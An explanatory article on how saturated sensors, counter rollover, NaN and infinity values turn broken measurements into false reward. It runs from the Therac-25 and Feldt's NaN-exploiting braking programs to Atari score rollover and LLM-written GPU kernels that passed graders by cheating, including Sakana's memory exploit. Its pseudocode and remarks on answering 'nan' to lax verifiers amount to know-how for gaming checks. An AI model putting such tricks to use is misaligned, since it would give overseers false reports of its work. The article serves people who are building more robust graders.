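# Sensor saturation, counter overflow and not-a-number values as sources of false reward

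## What happens when a quantity goes past the limits of the instrument that measures it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brought higher rewards. Evolutionary computation similarly breeds generations of candidate designs and keeps those with the best score, called fitness. Lehman, Clune and colleagues give an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. In both methods, the designer wants something done in the world or in a simulation of it, but the learner receives only a measurement of how well it was done.

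An instrument is anything that makes a measurement, such as a thermometer, a lap counter, a timer or a few lines of scoring code. Every instrument has a measuring range, which is the range of true values over which its readings can be trusted. Outside that range, it usually still produces a reading. The bad reading is often only a nuisance, but it can produce false reward if it happens to score well. Lehman and colleagues collected an anecdote about a simulated aircraft brake in which violent braking earned perfect scores because the force calculation failed at extreme values.

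### From the world to the learner

Suppose a controller is learning to hold a kiln at 1,000 °C. A sensor converts the kiln's actual temperature into a reading, which the computer stores in a number format such as a 16-bit integer or a 64-bit floating-point number. A scoring rule then turns the stored number into a score. The score might be minus the distance between the reading and 1,000, so that a reading of exactly 1,000 scores 0 and any other reading scores less. The controller adjusts its behavior based on that score.

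Each link in the chain passes on only its output, which leaves very little room for a warning by the end. Language model training has a similar chain, but in place of the kiln's thermometer it has a verifier, a program or second model that checks an output and returns the reward. In TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, *grpo_trainer.py* defines a reward function as one that returns a list of floating-point numbers, with the special value None allowed in place of a number.

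The usual vocabulary for the two ends of it comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The true reward is what the designer wanted to reward, and the observed reward is the number the learner actually receives. Between them sits a corruption function C, which may differ from one state s of the world to another:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

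Where the instrument works, C_s returns its input unchanged. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower gives it the maximum observed reward, by short-circuiting its reward sensor or causing a buffer overflow. With rewards running from 0 to 1, C_shower turns every true reward into 1. The example is convenient because the fault is entirely in the measurement. (A buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, is a different fault from the arithmetic overflow discussed below.)

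"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses "reward corruption" broadly enough to include a real boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. That agent was reward hacking, because it raised the observed reward without doing what the designers wanted. But its points may well have been counted correctly; the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. The term "reward corruption" is more useful when limited to differences between true and observed reward that arise in measuring or reporting.

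Two of the paper's theoretical points apply directly to instruments past their limits. The first is that the observed reward can be far from the true one. Everitt and colleagues do not assume that the difference is always small, as it is with ordinary sensor noise, because all their examples violate that assumption. A state can have a true reward of zero and an observed reward at the top of the scale.

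A learner cannot tell from its observed rewards alone which of them are corrupt. For any world, we can construct a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The learner sees identical numbers in both worlds, yet a policy that collects a lot of true reward in one collects little in the other. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses this construction to prove that, if every true reward function and every corruption function remains possible, every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy for that world) is at least half that of the worst policy. A robot that receives high reward in the shower therefore has no more reason to suspect that reward than the one it gets for baking cakes. Some knowledge of where the instrument can fail has to come from outside the reward. The paper's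 positive results all assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

### Five things an instrument can do

An instrument can clip, or saturate, which means it reports its highest or lowest value for everything beyond that limit. If the kiln's sensor tops out at 1,000 °C, a true temperature of 1,400 °C reads as 1,000 °C, and the controller scores a perfect 0 even though the pots are melting. Clipped readings do not always look suspicious. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how, in April 1986, the physicist at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, tried to measure the radiation that a faulty treatment machine, the Therac-25, had been giving patients. He read about 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber, the radiation detector, had saturated. After extending its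 range, he estimated the dose at over 4,000 rads. Some systems clip deliberately. For example, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* documents an option that clamps each reward to a chosen interval before rescaling it.

A counter that goes past its maximum can roll over to its minimum. One byte holds the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0. If a warehouse robot loses a point for each box it drops and the count is stored in one byte, the penalty is 255 points for 255 dropped boxes, 0 for 256, and 44 for 300. Formats that also hold negative numbers roll over from the largest positive value to the most negative, which can turn a penalty into a bonus. Oracle's *Types, Values, and Variables*, the chapter of the Java language reference on numbers, multiplies one million by itself in 32-bit integers and gets −727,379,968. A scoring rule that subtracted this result as a penalty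 would add more than 727 million points.

When a result is too large for the format, floating-point arithmetic can return a special value. The ordinary 64-bit format runs up to about 1.8 × 10^308, so in Oracle's example, multiplying 10^308 by ten gives infinity. Dividing by zero also produces special values. If a runner's score is metres per second and the timer sticks at zero, running 5 metres gives a score of infinity, while running 0 metres gives 0/0, which is NaN (not-a-number), the value that marks an undefined result.

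At the other end of the scale, a result can be too close to zero for the format, and it rounds, often to zero. This is underflow. Oracle's example repeatedly divides π × 10^−305 by 100,000. The first three results keep 14, 10 and 4 significant digits, and the fourth is 0.0. For a reward, this matters most when the small quantity is an error or a penalty, because underflow can make a tiny positive error equal to zero even though the two may imply very different things about the solution.

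Finally, the instrument can raise an error, and later code can catch it and substitute a default value. This happened in Open-R1, Hugging Face's open project for training reasoning models. Its reward function for mathematics problems compared the model's answer with a reference answer, and returned 1.0, full marks, when it could not parse the reference answer. *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025) reports that the failure message kept appearing during training, and quotes the code, where the programmers explained in a comment, "we reward 1 to skip this example".

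Lynnzake was training with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and learns from how their rewards differ. A broken reference answer breaks the check for every sampled answer to that question, so they all get 1.0. If no other reward is in play, there is no difference to learn from, and the example is more or less skipped. But agulati18, in *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, objected that the default artificially inflated the reported score. Such inflation is hard to notice when a single function serves as reward, metric and answer extractor, which *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* says is the case in most open pipelines of this type. A fix described by lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*, replaced the reward for failed parses in April 2025. The equivalent function in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*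 now returns None for an unparseable reference answer, and according to TRL's *GRPO trainer*, the trainer ignores None and adds up only the valid rewards.

### The rules of floating-point and integer arithmetic

Most processors and programming languages follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers, whose current edition is IEEE (2019). When an operation overflows or has no defined result, the standard's default is to deliver a substitute value, raise a status flag and continue. A program that never checks the flag goes on computing with the substitute.

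In the usual rounding mode, which rounds to the nearest representable number, floating-point overflow gives infinity with the appropriate sign. If a program has selected rounding toward zero, overflow instead gives the format's largest finite number, and so behaves like clipping. Adding or subtracting any finite number leaves infinity unchanged. Positive infinity is greater than every finite number, so a candidate with that score ranks above all candidates with finite scores.

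Some operations on infinities, such as infinity minus infinity, have no sensible answer and give NaN. A scoring rule that rewards improvement by subtracting the last attempt's score from the current one therefore returns NaN rather than zero once both scores have overflowed to infinity. Infinity divided by infinity, zero times infinity, zero divided by zero and the square root of a negative number also give NaN. Further arithmetic on a NaN generally gives NaN again, and only the operation that first produced it raises an error flag.

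A comparison involving NaN returns a plain true or false, with no trace that one side was undefined. IEEE defines NaN as unordered with everything, including itself, so the comparisons <, ≤, > and ≥ are all false if either side is NaN. So is =, while ≠ is true, which is why programmers test for NaN by checking whether a value differs from itself. For real numbers, "x is not less than y" and "x is at least y" mean the same thing, but IEEE warns that if x or y is NaN, the first is true and the second is false.

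Unlike floating-point formats, the common integer formats have no bit pattern for infinity or NaN, so a result that does not fit comes out as some other ordinary integer. According to Oracle, Java's integer operators give no indication of overflow. Dividing an integer by zero in Java does raise an error, which normally halts the program, but dividing the floating-point number 1.0 by 0.0 returns infinity.

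This difference determines what a later check can catch. A range check tests that a reading is finite and lies within limits declared in advance. It will catch an infinity, and it will catch a NaN if the programmer has written it carefully. It won't catch a count of 44 dropped boxes when the real number was 300, because 44 is a possible count. Converting a NaN or an infinity to an ordinary integer can also destroy the evidence, because the integer cannot represent either one, so IEEE calls for the conversion to signal an exception.

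Library guides often summarize these rules loosely. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the manual for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, lists infinity times 1 among the operations that return NaN, but the result is infinity; infinity times 0 is the undefined operation. The page also gives 0/0 as a "signaling" NaN, which raises an exception whenever a program computes with it, but the standard prescribes a quiet NaN. It describes division by zero as the only operation that signals an exception, although under the standard all five types of exception signal and then let the program continue by default. Python's reference manual once gave NaN ≠ NaN as false, an error that Gamble (2019) reported in *Incorrect description of != involving NaN operands*.

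The Stable-Baselines3 guide is right, though, that NaNs and infinities may not crash a training run and can spread until they corrupt the whole model. It also shows that the response to a numerical fault depends on the software. Plain Python raises an error on division by zero, while the numerical library NumPy prints a warning and continues by default. Even with NumPy set to raise an error on every floating-point fault, adding 1 to an existing NaN raises no error.

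### The Therac-25 counter

These failures can happen without an optimiser. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. A one-byte counter caused the last of them, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State.

The machine treated patients with electrons or X-rays, and a rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each. A third turntable position, called field-light, put a mirror there instead, to show the operator where the beam would fall on the patient's skin. The beam was not supposed to come on in that position. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about a hundred times the current used for electron treatment, because the equipment in its path absorbed so much of the beam.

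Leveson and Turner describe a software routine that ran repeatedly while the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was being set up. Each pass added one to a shared variable named Class3, evidently because the programmer wanted to keep it nonzero. If Class3 was nonzero, a second routine checked the position of the upper collimator, part of the turntable assembly. If it was zero, the second routine treated the settings as consistent and skipped the check. But Class3 was one byte long, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and at that moment the machine could not detect a turntable in the wrong place.

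On 17 January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button, or typed the equivalent command, at such a moment, with the turntable still at field-light. The software turned on the full 25-million-volt beam without the X-ray target or the scanning that spreads out an electron beam. The console showed no dose. When the machine paused, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient was prescribed 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose, though he also had terminal cancer.

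The setup routine ran several hundred times in an ordinary setup, so Class3 must have passed through zero on most working days without consequence. This made the fault hard to find, because the machine worked perfectly in tests by AECL's engineers and they could not reproduce the overdose. Once they had read the code, the fix was simply to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

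The byte's rollover made the failure possible, but it was not the only cause. Leveson and Turner classify the fault as a type of race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two routines, and they caution against naming a single cause for any accident. The earlier Therac-20 had related software problems but injured nobody, because it kept independent hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 had largely replaced with software. An operator triggered the Therac-25 fault by accident, by pressing a button at the wrong instant. A learner that makes millions of attempts and repeats the rewarded ones is much more likely to find such a fault.

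### Failing open and failing closed

In the Therac-25, the out-of-range value became the one number that meant "safe". A system that treats an invalid reading as a pass fails open, and one that treats it as no pass fails closed. "Open" here means letting something through, as an open gate does. Electrical engineers use "fails open" in almost the opposite sense: when Leveson and Turner mention a resistor that "fails open", they mean that the circuit breaks and no current flows.

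Whether a verifier accepts or rejects a NaN can depend on a seemingly stylistic choice in how the check is written. Suppose a verifier should accept an answer whose error is no more than 0.1. One programmer writes "reject if the error is greater than 0.1" and another writes "accept if the error is at most 0.1". The two rules agree for every real number, but if the error is NaN, both comparisons are false. The first verifier then fails open, accepting the answer because nothing triggered a rejection, while the second rejects it.

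Limiting a score to the interval from 0 to 1 hides a similar choice. Intel's *Nios II Custom Instruction User Guide* describes hardware in which the minimum or maximum of a NaN and a number is the number. On such hardware, taking the smaller of the score and 1, and then the larger of that result and 0, turns a NaN into 1, full marks. Doing the two steps in the opposite order turns it into 0. (In other implementations the NaN comes through both steps intact.)

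Zero is not always a safe default. In the kiln, the score is minus the distance from the target, so a broken instrument that returns 0 produces the best possible score. A programmer might reasonably choose 0 after seeing Open-R1, which returned 1.0, the top of its scale, when it could not read the reference answer.

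## How can a not-a-number earn a perfect score?

Zero was also the best possible score in the aircraft brake experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell. Robert Feldt, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, ran the experiment in the late 1990s and wrote about it several times. In both his account and the retelling, useless programs earned perfect scores, but the two differ on which number broke the simulator.

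### The braking task

Some critical systems run several versions of the same program and take a majority vote, which helps only if the versions don't all make the same mistake. Because programmers with similar training often make the same mistakes, Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, proposed using genetic programming instead to produce versions that fail in different ways. In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. The better-scoring ones swap parts to form the next generation, and the system changes some parts at random.

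Feldt's programs had to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. It runs once for every 10 metres of cable. Each time, it receives the length of cable already out and the speed at which the drum is turning, and it returns the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with up to 88 million joules of energy to get rid of. The program should:

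- stop the aircraft as close as possible to a target distance, which Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, his doctoral thesis, gives as 275 metres;
- stop it before 335 metres, the critical length of the tape;
- keep the force in the cable or tape to 360 kilonewtons (kN) or less;
- keep the deceleration of the pilot to 2.8 g or less;
- keep the retarding force within the structural limit of the aircraft, which depends on its mass and speed.

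Feldt used an existing simulator, translated from C into Java. It calculated the aircraft's position, velocity and deceleration, and the forces in the system, in steps of 62.5 milliseconds.

A scoring routine then turned each simulated landing into penalties. If the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that criterion, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving at that point. A near miss therefore received a smaller penalty than no attempt at all. The other three criteria, which covered the cable, the pilot and the airframe, worked similarly. Half of the experiment's settings added a small penalty for stopping away from the target distance. The penalties were summed over all four criteria and 25 test landings, and a perfect program scored zero.

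Each run bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations. Feldt did five runs at each of 16 settings and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 landings, and the average program on about 1,299. In his thesis, Feldt concludes that the task was too hard for the algorithm.

### How the fault spread

*An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) explains that the task had looked easy in an earlier attempt because a program could return NaN in one specific state of the simulation and make the simulator register success "without expending any energy". A real brake would have had to absorb all of the aircraft's energy.

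Soon every program in the population used the trick. The settings of the published experiment give an idea of how fast this can happen. Feldt, in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists a tournament size of five, which means that the system draws five programs at random and lets the one with the lowest penalty reproduce. A program with a perfect score wins every tournament it enters, except against its equals. If a fraction p of the population has a perfect score, the fraction of tournaments that such programs win is

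1 − (1 − p)^5

If they start as one program in 1,000, their share of the population rises to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12%, 46%, 96% and then practically 100% in six of the 200 generations. The real spread would have been slower, because swapping parts between programs and changing them at random break some of the copies.

The software did not flag the fault. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected a long search and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Feldt writes that the fault was easy to spot once he traced a simulated landing by one of the programs. He repaired it, reviewed the simulation software again for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

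More testing of the same kind might not have helped. The final test on 10,000 landings used the same simulator and recorded a failure if any value exceeded its limit. If the code followed that wording literally, a NaN would have passed. Feldt warned in 1998 that the evaluation environment is a single point of failure because it judges every program. The exploit would also have defeated the purpose of the experiment, since versions that all depend on the same fault fail together and a majority vote among them can't catch the failure.

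### Two accounts of one fault

In 2020, Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, published a version that involves overflow and does not mention NaN. The programs won by creating a force so large that the calculation of the force on the aircraft's hook overflowed and rolled over to zero, which implied no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

Feldt's programs calculated in floating point, where an overflow gives infinity rather than rolling over as Java's integers do. An infinite force would not have helped a program, because infinity exceeds every limit. Even an integer overflow gives exactly zero only in special cases, such as 65,536 × 65,536 in 32-bit arithmetic.

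However, an overflow can lead to a NaN, which would make both accounts partly right. This is an inference, since Feldt does not describe the steps. The evolved programs could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and in half of the settings they could also use the exponential function. Applying that function twice to 10 gives about e^22,026, far beyond the largest 64-bit floating-point number, so the result is infinity. Subtracting this infinity from itself, or dividing it by itself, gives NaN. A system that assembles programs from random pieces could easily produce such an expression. Alternatively, a program might have returned an infinite brake pressure, and the simulator might then have subtracted one infinite quantity from another.

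The zero in the later account could also have come from a NaN. Java converts a NaN to the integer 0, so if the simulator ever stored the force as an integer, a NaN would have become a force of exactly zero. Someone may also have simplified the story in retelling it, and the only zero may have been the penalty.

Where the accounts conflict, the 2002 report is probably the better evidence. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, and he mentions the NaN in two passages. Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes much later through a call to mailing lists. They describe the collection as fact-checked, but their version puts the braking system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's papers put it on a runway.

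### A reconstruction in pseudocode

A few lines of pseudocode show how a NaN could escape a penalty. They are a reconstruction, not Feldt's code. Suppose that the scoring routine checks the cable force like this:

```
if force > 360:
    penalty = penalty + 800
```

A NaN force escapes this penalty, just as a NaN error got past the verifier that rejects errors greater than 0.1. The same rule written the other way round catches it:

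```
if not (force <= 360):
    penalty = penalty + 800
```

The two rules differ only for NaN:

| Force (kN) | Penalty with "force > 360" | Penalty with "not (force <= 360)" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 800 |
| infinity | 800 | 800 |
| NaN | 0 | 800 |

A programmer who tests the first rule with ordinary forces, or even with an infinite one, will see it work correctly. A penalty that never fires is not informative either, because a broken comparison would produce the same result. Feldt, for example, found that none of 400 evolved programs broke the cable limit, and he reasonably suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might do, but a broken comparison could also explain his finding.

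Escaping the force penalties isn't enough for a perfect score, because the program also has to stop the aircraft. Suppose that the simulator repeats the following steps, starting with a peak force of zero. (For simplicity, the program here runs at every time step and receives the aircraft's velocity rather than the drum's.)

```
while velocity > 0 and position < 335:
    pressure = program(position, velocity)
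    force = brake_force(pressure)
    if force > peak_force:
        peak_force = force
    position = position + velocity * step
    velocity = velocity - (force / mass) * step
```

Suppose a program applies no pressure until the aircraft is close to 275 metres, and then returns NaN. The force and then the velocity become NaN. The condition "velocity > 0" is false for a NaN, so the loop ends as if the aircraft had stopped. The position is still an ordinary number near 275, because the loop updated it before the velocity. The peak force is still zero, because a NaN is not greater than zero. The simulation therefore records a gentle stop in the right place, although the aircraft never slowed down. This would fit both of Feldt's details, that the NaN had to occur in a specific state of the simulation and that the stop took no energy.

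The order of the last two lines matters. If the simulator updated the velocity first, the position would become NaN as well, and so would any penalty that depends on the distance from the target. The program's total would then be NaN instead of zero.

Programs with a NaN total would probably not have taken over the population. A typical tournament makes the first program drawn the provisional winner and replaces it whenever a later one has a lower penalty. Every "lower than" comparison with NaN is false, so a program with a NaN total wins if it is drawn first and loses otherwise. If 10% of the population has a NaN total, about 10% of the winners will too, so selection neither favours nor removes these programs. Since Feldt saw the exploit spread to every program, the simulator had probably turned the NaN into a real zero before the tournaments began.

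Other ranking routines treat NaN as the largest value. Java's standard sort for floating-point numbers places NaN above positive infinity, and NumPy's function for finding the largest entry in a list returns the position of a NaN if there is one. Either routine could put a NaN in first place on a leaderboard where the highest number wins.

### NaN and infinity in recent graders

Clear first-hand reports from 2025 and 2026 of an optimiser earning reward through a NaN or an infinity are hard to find, but the programming mistakes that would allow it are easy to find. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks programs written in Scala, examined 103 functions, nine of which compared floating-point numbers. All nine lacked proper handling of NaN, and two returned a valid-looking output for a NaN input. In one function, the programmer stated in comments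 that if the comparison is false, the input must be valid and within range. No optimiser was involved in these bugs, but the first rule above depends on the same assumption.

A language model could trigger this mistake by answering "nan" to a mathematics question. Python's standard function for reading a number from text converts that word to a NaN. If the verifier rejects an answer only when its distance from the reference answer exceeds a tolerance, "nan" earns full marks on every question. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists eleven realistic mistakes in the verifiers used to train language models, including a tolerance so loose that nearby wrong numbers pass. The list does not include NaNs, so test cases built only from it would miss this mistake.

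Most of the other recent evidence concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Language models now write these kernels, and a grader typically runs the new kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs, compares the outputs, and then measures the speed. The grader in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) counts an output as correct only if its largest difference from the reference is less than 0.001. A NaN difference is not less than 0.001, so this rule rejects it. But if the function that finds the largest difference skips NaNs, an output containing them could pass.

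Infinity can get past a rule that stops NaN. Many graders allow a larger error when the reference value is larger. With the common tolerances of 0.01, they accept a candidate value c against a reference value r if

|c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

If r has overflowed to infinity, both sides are infinite for every finite c. Infinity is less than or equal to infinity, so the grader accepts any finite c, such as 5 or −12. The comparison functions in NumPy and PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, treat infinities separately to prevent this. A grader written from the formula alone lacks this protection.

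Sometimes NaN is the right answer, and a grader that always rejects it will fail correct work. This happened in PyTorch's benchmark suite, which checks that an optimised version of a model gives the same output as the original. For some models, it was hard to generate random inputs that avoided NaNs, so correct optimisations appeared to fail. A change from around 2022, *Allow equal_nan in correctness check*, added an option for such models that counts matching NaNs as equal. The option is reasonable, but if the original outputs only NaNs, a program that returns only NaNs will pass without doing any of the model's computation.

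Kernels much more often have the opposite fault and return an ordinary number where they should return a NaN. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 machine-written kernels from a public dataset, all of which had passed the dataset creators' checks and had a recorded speed-up. They placed NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and required the kernel's output to have them in the same positions as the reference output, with the same signs. About a third of the kernels (868) failed, mostly because they silently replaced a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number.

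These 868 kernels passed on ordinary numbers, because the usual test draws a few random inputs, which normally contain no NaNs or infinities. Calling them exploits would therefore be misleading. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support NaNs or infinities, but they argue that each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module and should do what that module does. Their result still matters for training, because the dataset consists of examples for fine-tuning language models, and a model trained on them may learn to write kernels that hide NaNs. Tightening the tolerance would not help, since a tolerance only limits the difference between two ordinary numbers.

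The known cases of AI agents cheating on kernel benchmarks mostly involve methods other than NaN values. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, rejected 589 agent submissions for reward hacking, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Most of the others interfered with the timing or reused stored results. None of the reported categories involves NaN or infinity.

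One contest, run by the programming community GPU MODE, did guard against not-a-number values explicitly. Entrants had to decompose matrices into their eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and the checker accepted a solution only if every output value was finite. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes how a false time of 1.203 milliseconds still briefly led the contest. It came from a cached result, which passed this check because its values were finite.

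The shortage of NaN exploits in these reports is only weak evidence that they are rare. The *SOL-ExecBench* figures include only the tricks that the checks detected, and a developer who finds a NaN in a reward function can often fix it in one line without reporting it. Feldt remarked in 2002 that other researchers had also seen evolution exploit their bugs, but that few mentioned it in their final papers. He quoted Peter Bentley, another researcher in evolutionary computation, as saying that "the bugs are never reported in any publication".

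## How have score counters and timers been exploited?

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports that an optimiser found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that was worth almost a million points.

### A bug in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes the colour of those it lands on. The next round begins once every cube has the right colour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play this and seven other games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. Each game had three training runs of 10 hours on 400 processors.

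One of the trained networks completed the first round of Q*bert and then kept hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second round never started, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why the game did this.

The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. The average over all 30 was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. If the 22 low-scoring games averaged less than 10,000, the other eight averaged about 960,000 to 987,000. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the network that used the exploit was simply a much better player.

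In this case the game really did award the points, so the fault was in the game and not in the counting. *Back to Basics* also describes a Q*bert player that stayed within the rules. It repeatedly jumped off the pyramid with an enemy close behind, losing a life but earning enough points for a new one.

A score near a million could easily have caused a counting error too. If a game's counter only goes up to 99,999, a score of 980,000 rolls it over nine times, and the program that reads the score has to detect each rollover. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not mention any rollover.

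### Reading a score that rolls over

Most research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs the games in an emulator and turns them into reinforcement learning problems. An Atari game does not output a reward, so ALE has to find the score in the console's memory. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that programmers had to do this separately for each of the 61 games that ALE then supported. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the software, the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next:

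reward(t) = score(t) − score(t − 1)

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. With a five-digit counter, the total can never exceed 99,999, however long the game lasts. The Q*bert result of nearly a million therefore means that either the counter had at least six digits or some software corrected for rollover.

Correcting for rollover is harder than it sounds. If a player with 99,950 points scores another 100, a five-digit counter rolls over to 50. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives a reward of −99,900, so the learner receives a huge penalty for playing well. The obvious fix is to add 100,000 whenever the score falls, which gives the correct reward of 100 in this case.

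But some games take points away. If the score drops from 500 to 400, the repaired rule turns the 100-point loss into a gain of 99,900. This error is the more dangerous of the two because a learner will repeat whatever caused it. A player could repeatedly lose 100 points and earn them back, collecting 100,000 points of observed reward in each cycle with no net change in the real score.

The two readings alone are not enough to determine which rule is right, because they give the true change only up to a multiple of 100,000. A fall from 500 to 400 could mean a change of −100, 99,900 or 199,900. The reader also has to know something about the game, such as the most points a player can gain in one step. If that maximum is 1,000, the reader can add 100,000 only when the result is a gain of 1,000 or less. The table compares the three rules, including how they handle a restart of the game.

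| Score before and after | True reward | Plain subtraction | Add 100,000 to every fall | Add 100,000 only if the gain is then at most 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,950 to 50 (player gains 100) | 100 | −99,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 to 400 (player loses 100) | −100 | −100 | 99,900 | −100 |
| 80,000 to 0 (game restarts) | 0 | −80,000 | 20,000 | −80,000 |

None of the rules handles the restart correctly, since a restart is neither a loss nor a rollover. The code that reads the score has to detect the end of the game separately. Programmers also had to work out this detection for each game, and they sometimes got it wrong. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a December 2017 fix to ALE's end-of-game detection in Q*bert. No entry from 2015 to May 2026 mentions score rollover, although some entries record only that the release fixed some games.

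At least three games in ALE had the rollover fault in 2019. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found that when a player of Asterix reached one million points, the software sent a reward of minus one million. During training, their agent's scores rose to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing the million mark many times before it died. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and they point out that the published Asterix scores of the Ape-X and Rainbow agents show the same pattern.

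The fault can reverse a comparison between two agents. If one agent earns 1,050,000 points and another earns 900,000, the reported scores are 50,000 and 900,000. An evolution strategy that ranks players by total score would then favour the weaker one, and might select for players that stop just short of a million. Many other Atari agents clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so for them the false penalty is no worse than any other loss. The error still distorts their reported scores, which use the unclipped points.

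Toromanoff and colleagues suggest a simple way to find such faults in other games. They saw no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games they tested, so they recommend tracking large negative rewards and ignoring any below that limit. Ignoring the reward loses only the few points the player scored in that step. But the limit has to suit the counter. If a three-digit score goes from 990 to 10, plain subtraction gives −980, which is above the limit and would not be ignored.

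Checking a score against what is possible can also reveal an error that looks like an ordinary success. One paper reported a score of 2,311,815 in the game Atlantis, the best published at the time. Toromanoff and colleagues considered it almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible to earn that many points in the 30 minutes of play agents were usually allowed.

### Rewarding speed

A timer is also a counter, and many systems now reward language models for making it stop early. The task is usually to write a GPU kernel that gives the same output as a reference program in less time. The score is the speed-up:

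speed-up = time of the reference / time of the new kernel

If the reference takes 10 milliseconds (ms), a kernel that takes 5 ms has a speed-up of 2, and one that takes 0.01 ms has a speed-up of 1,000. The speed-up grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero, and at zero it becomes infinite or causes an error.

This makes the score very sensitive to short times. Cutting the time from 10 ms to 5 ms raises the speed-up by only 1, while cutting it from 0.1 ms to 0.01 ms raises it by 900. A trick that makes a slow kernel appear to finish almost instantly can therefore raise the score far more than any real improvement. One such result can also distort an average. If 99 kernels have a speed-up of 1 and one has a false speed-up of 1,000, the average is almost 11.

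Researchers still use speed-up ratios as scores without setting an upper limit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), one task is to speed up an image-recognition network, and the score is the speed-up over PyTorch, "higher is better and uncapped".

The best-known correction of such results came from Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, and reports that a Twitter user examined some of Sakana's kernels and found them to be bogus. In Sakana's original report, Lange and his co-authors had described their collection of kernels as a "verified" dataset.

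Sakana then published a correction, which the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes. The company admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system could find other exploits too. Sakana apologised, said it had strengthened the correctness check and the timing, and promised to revise its paper.

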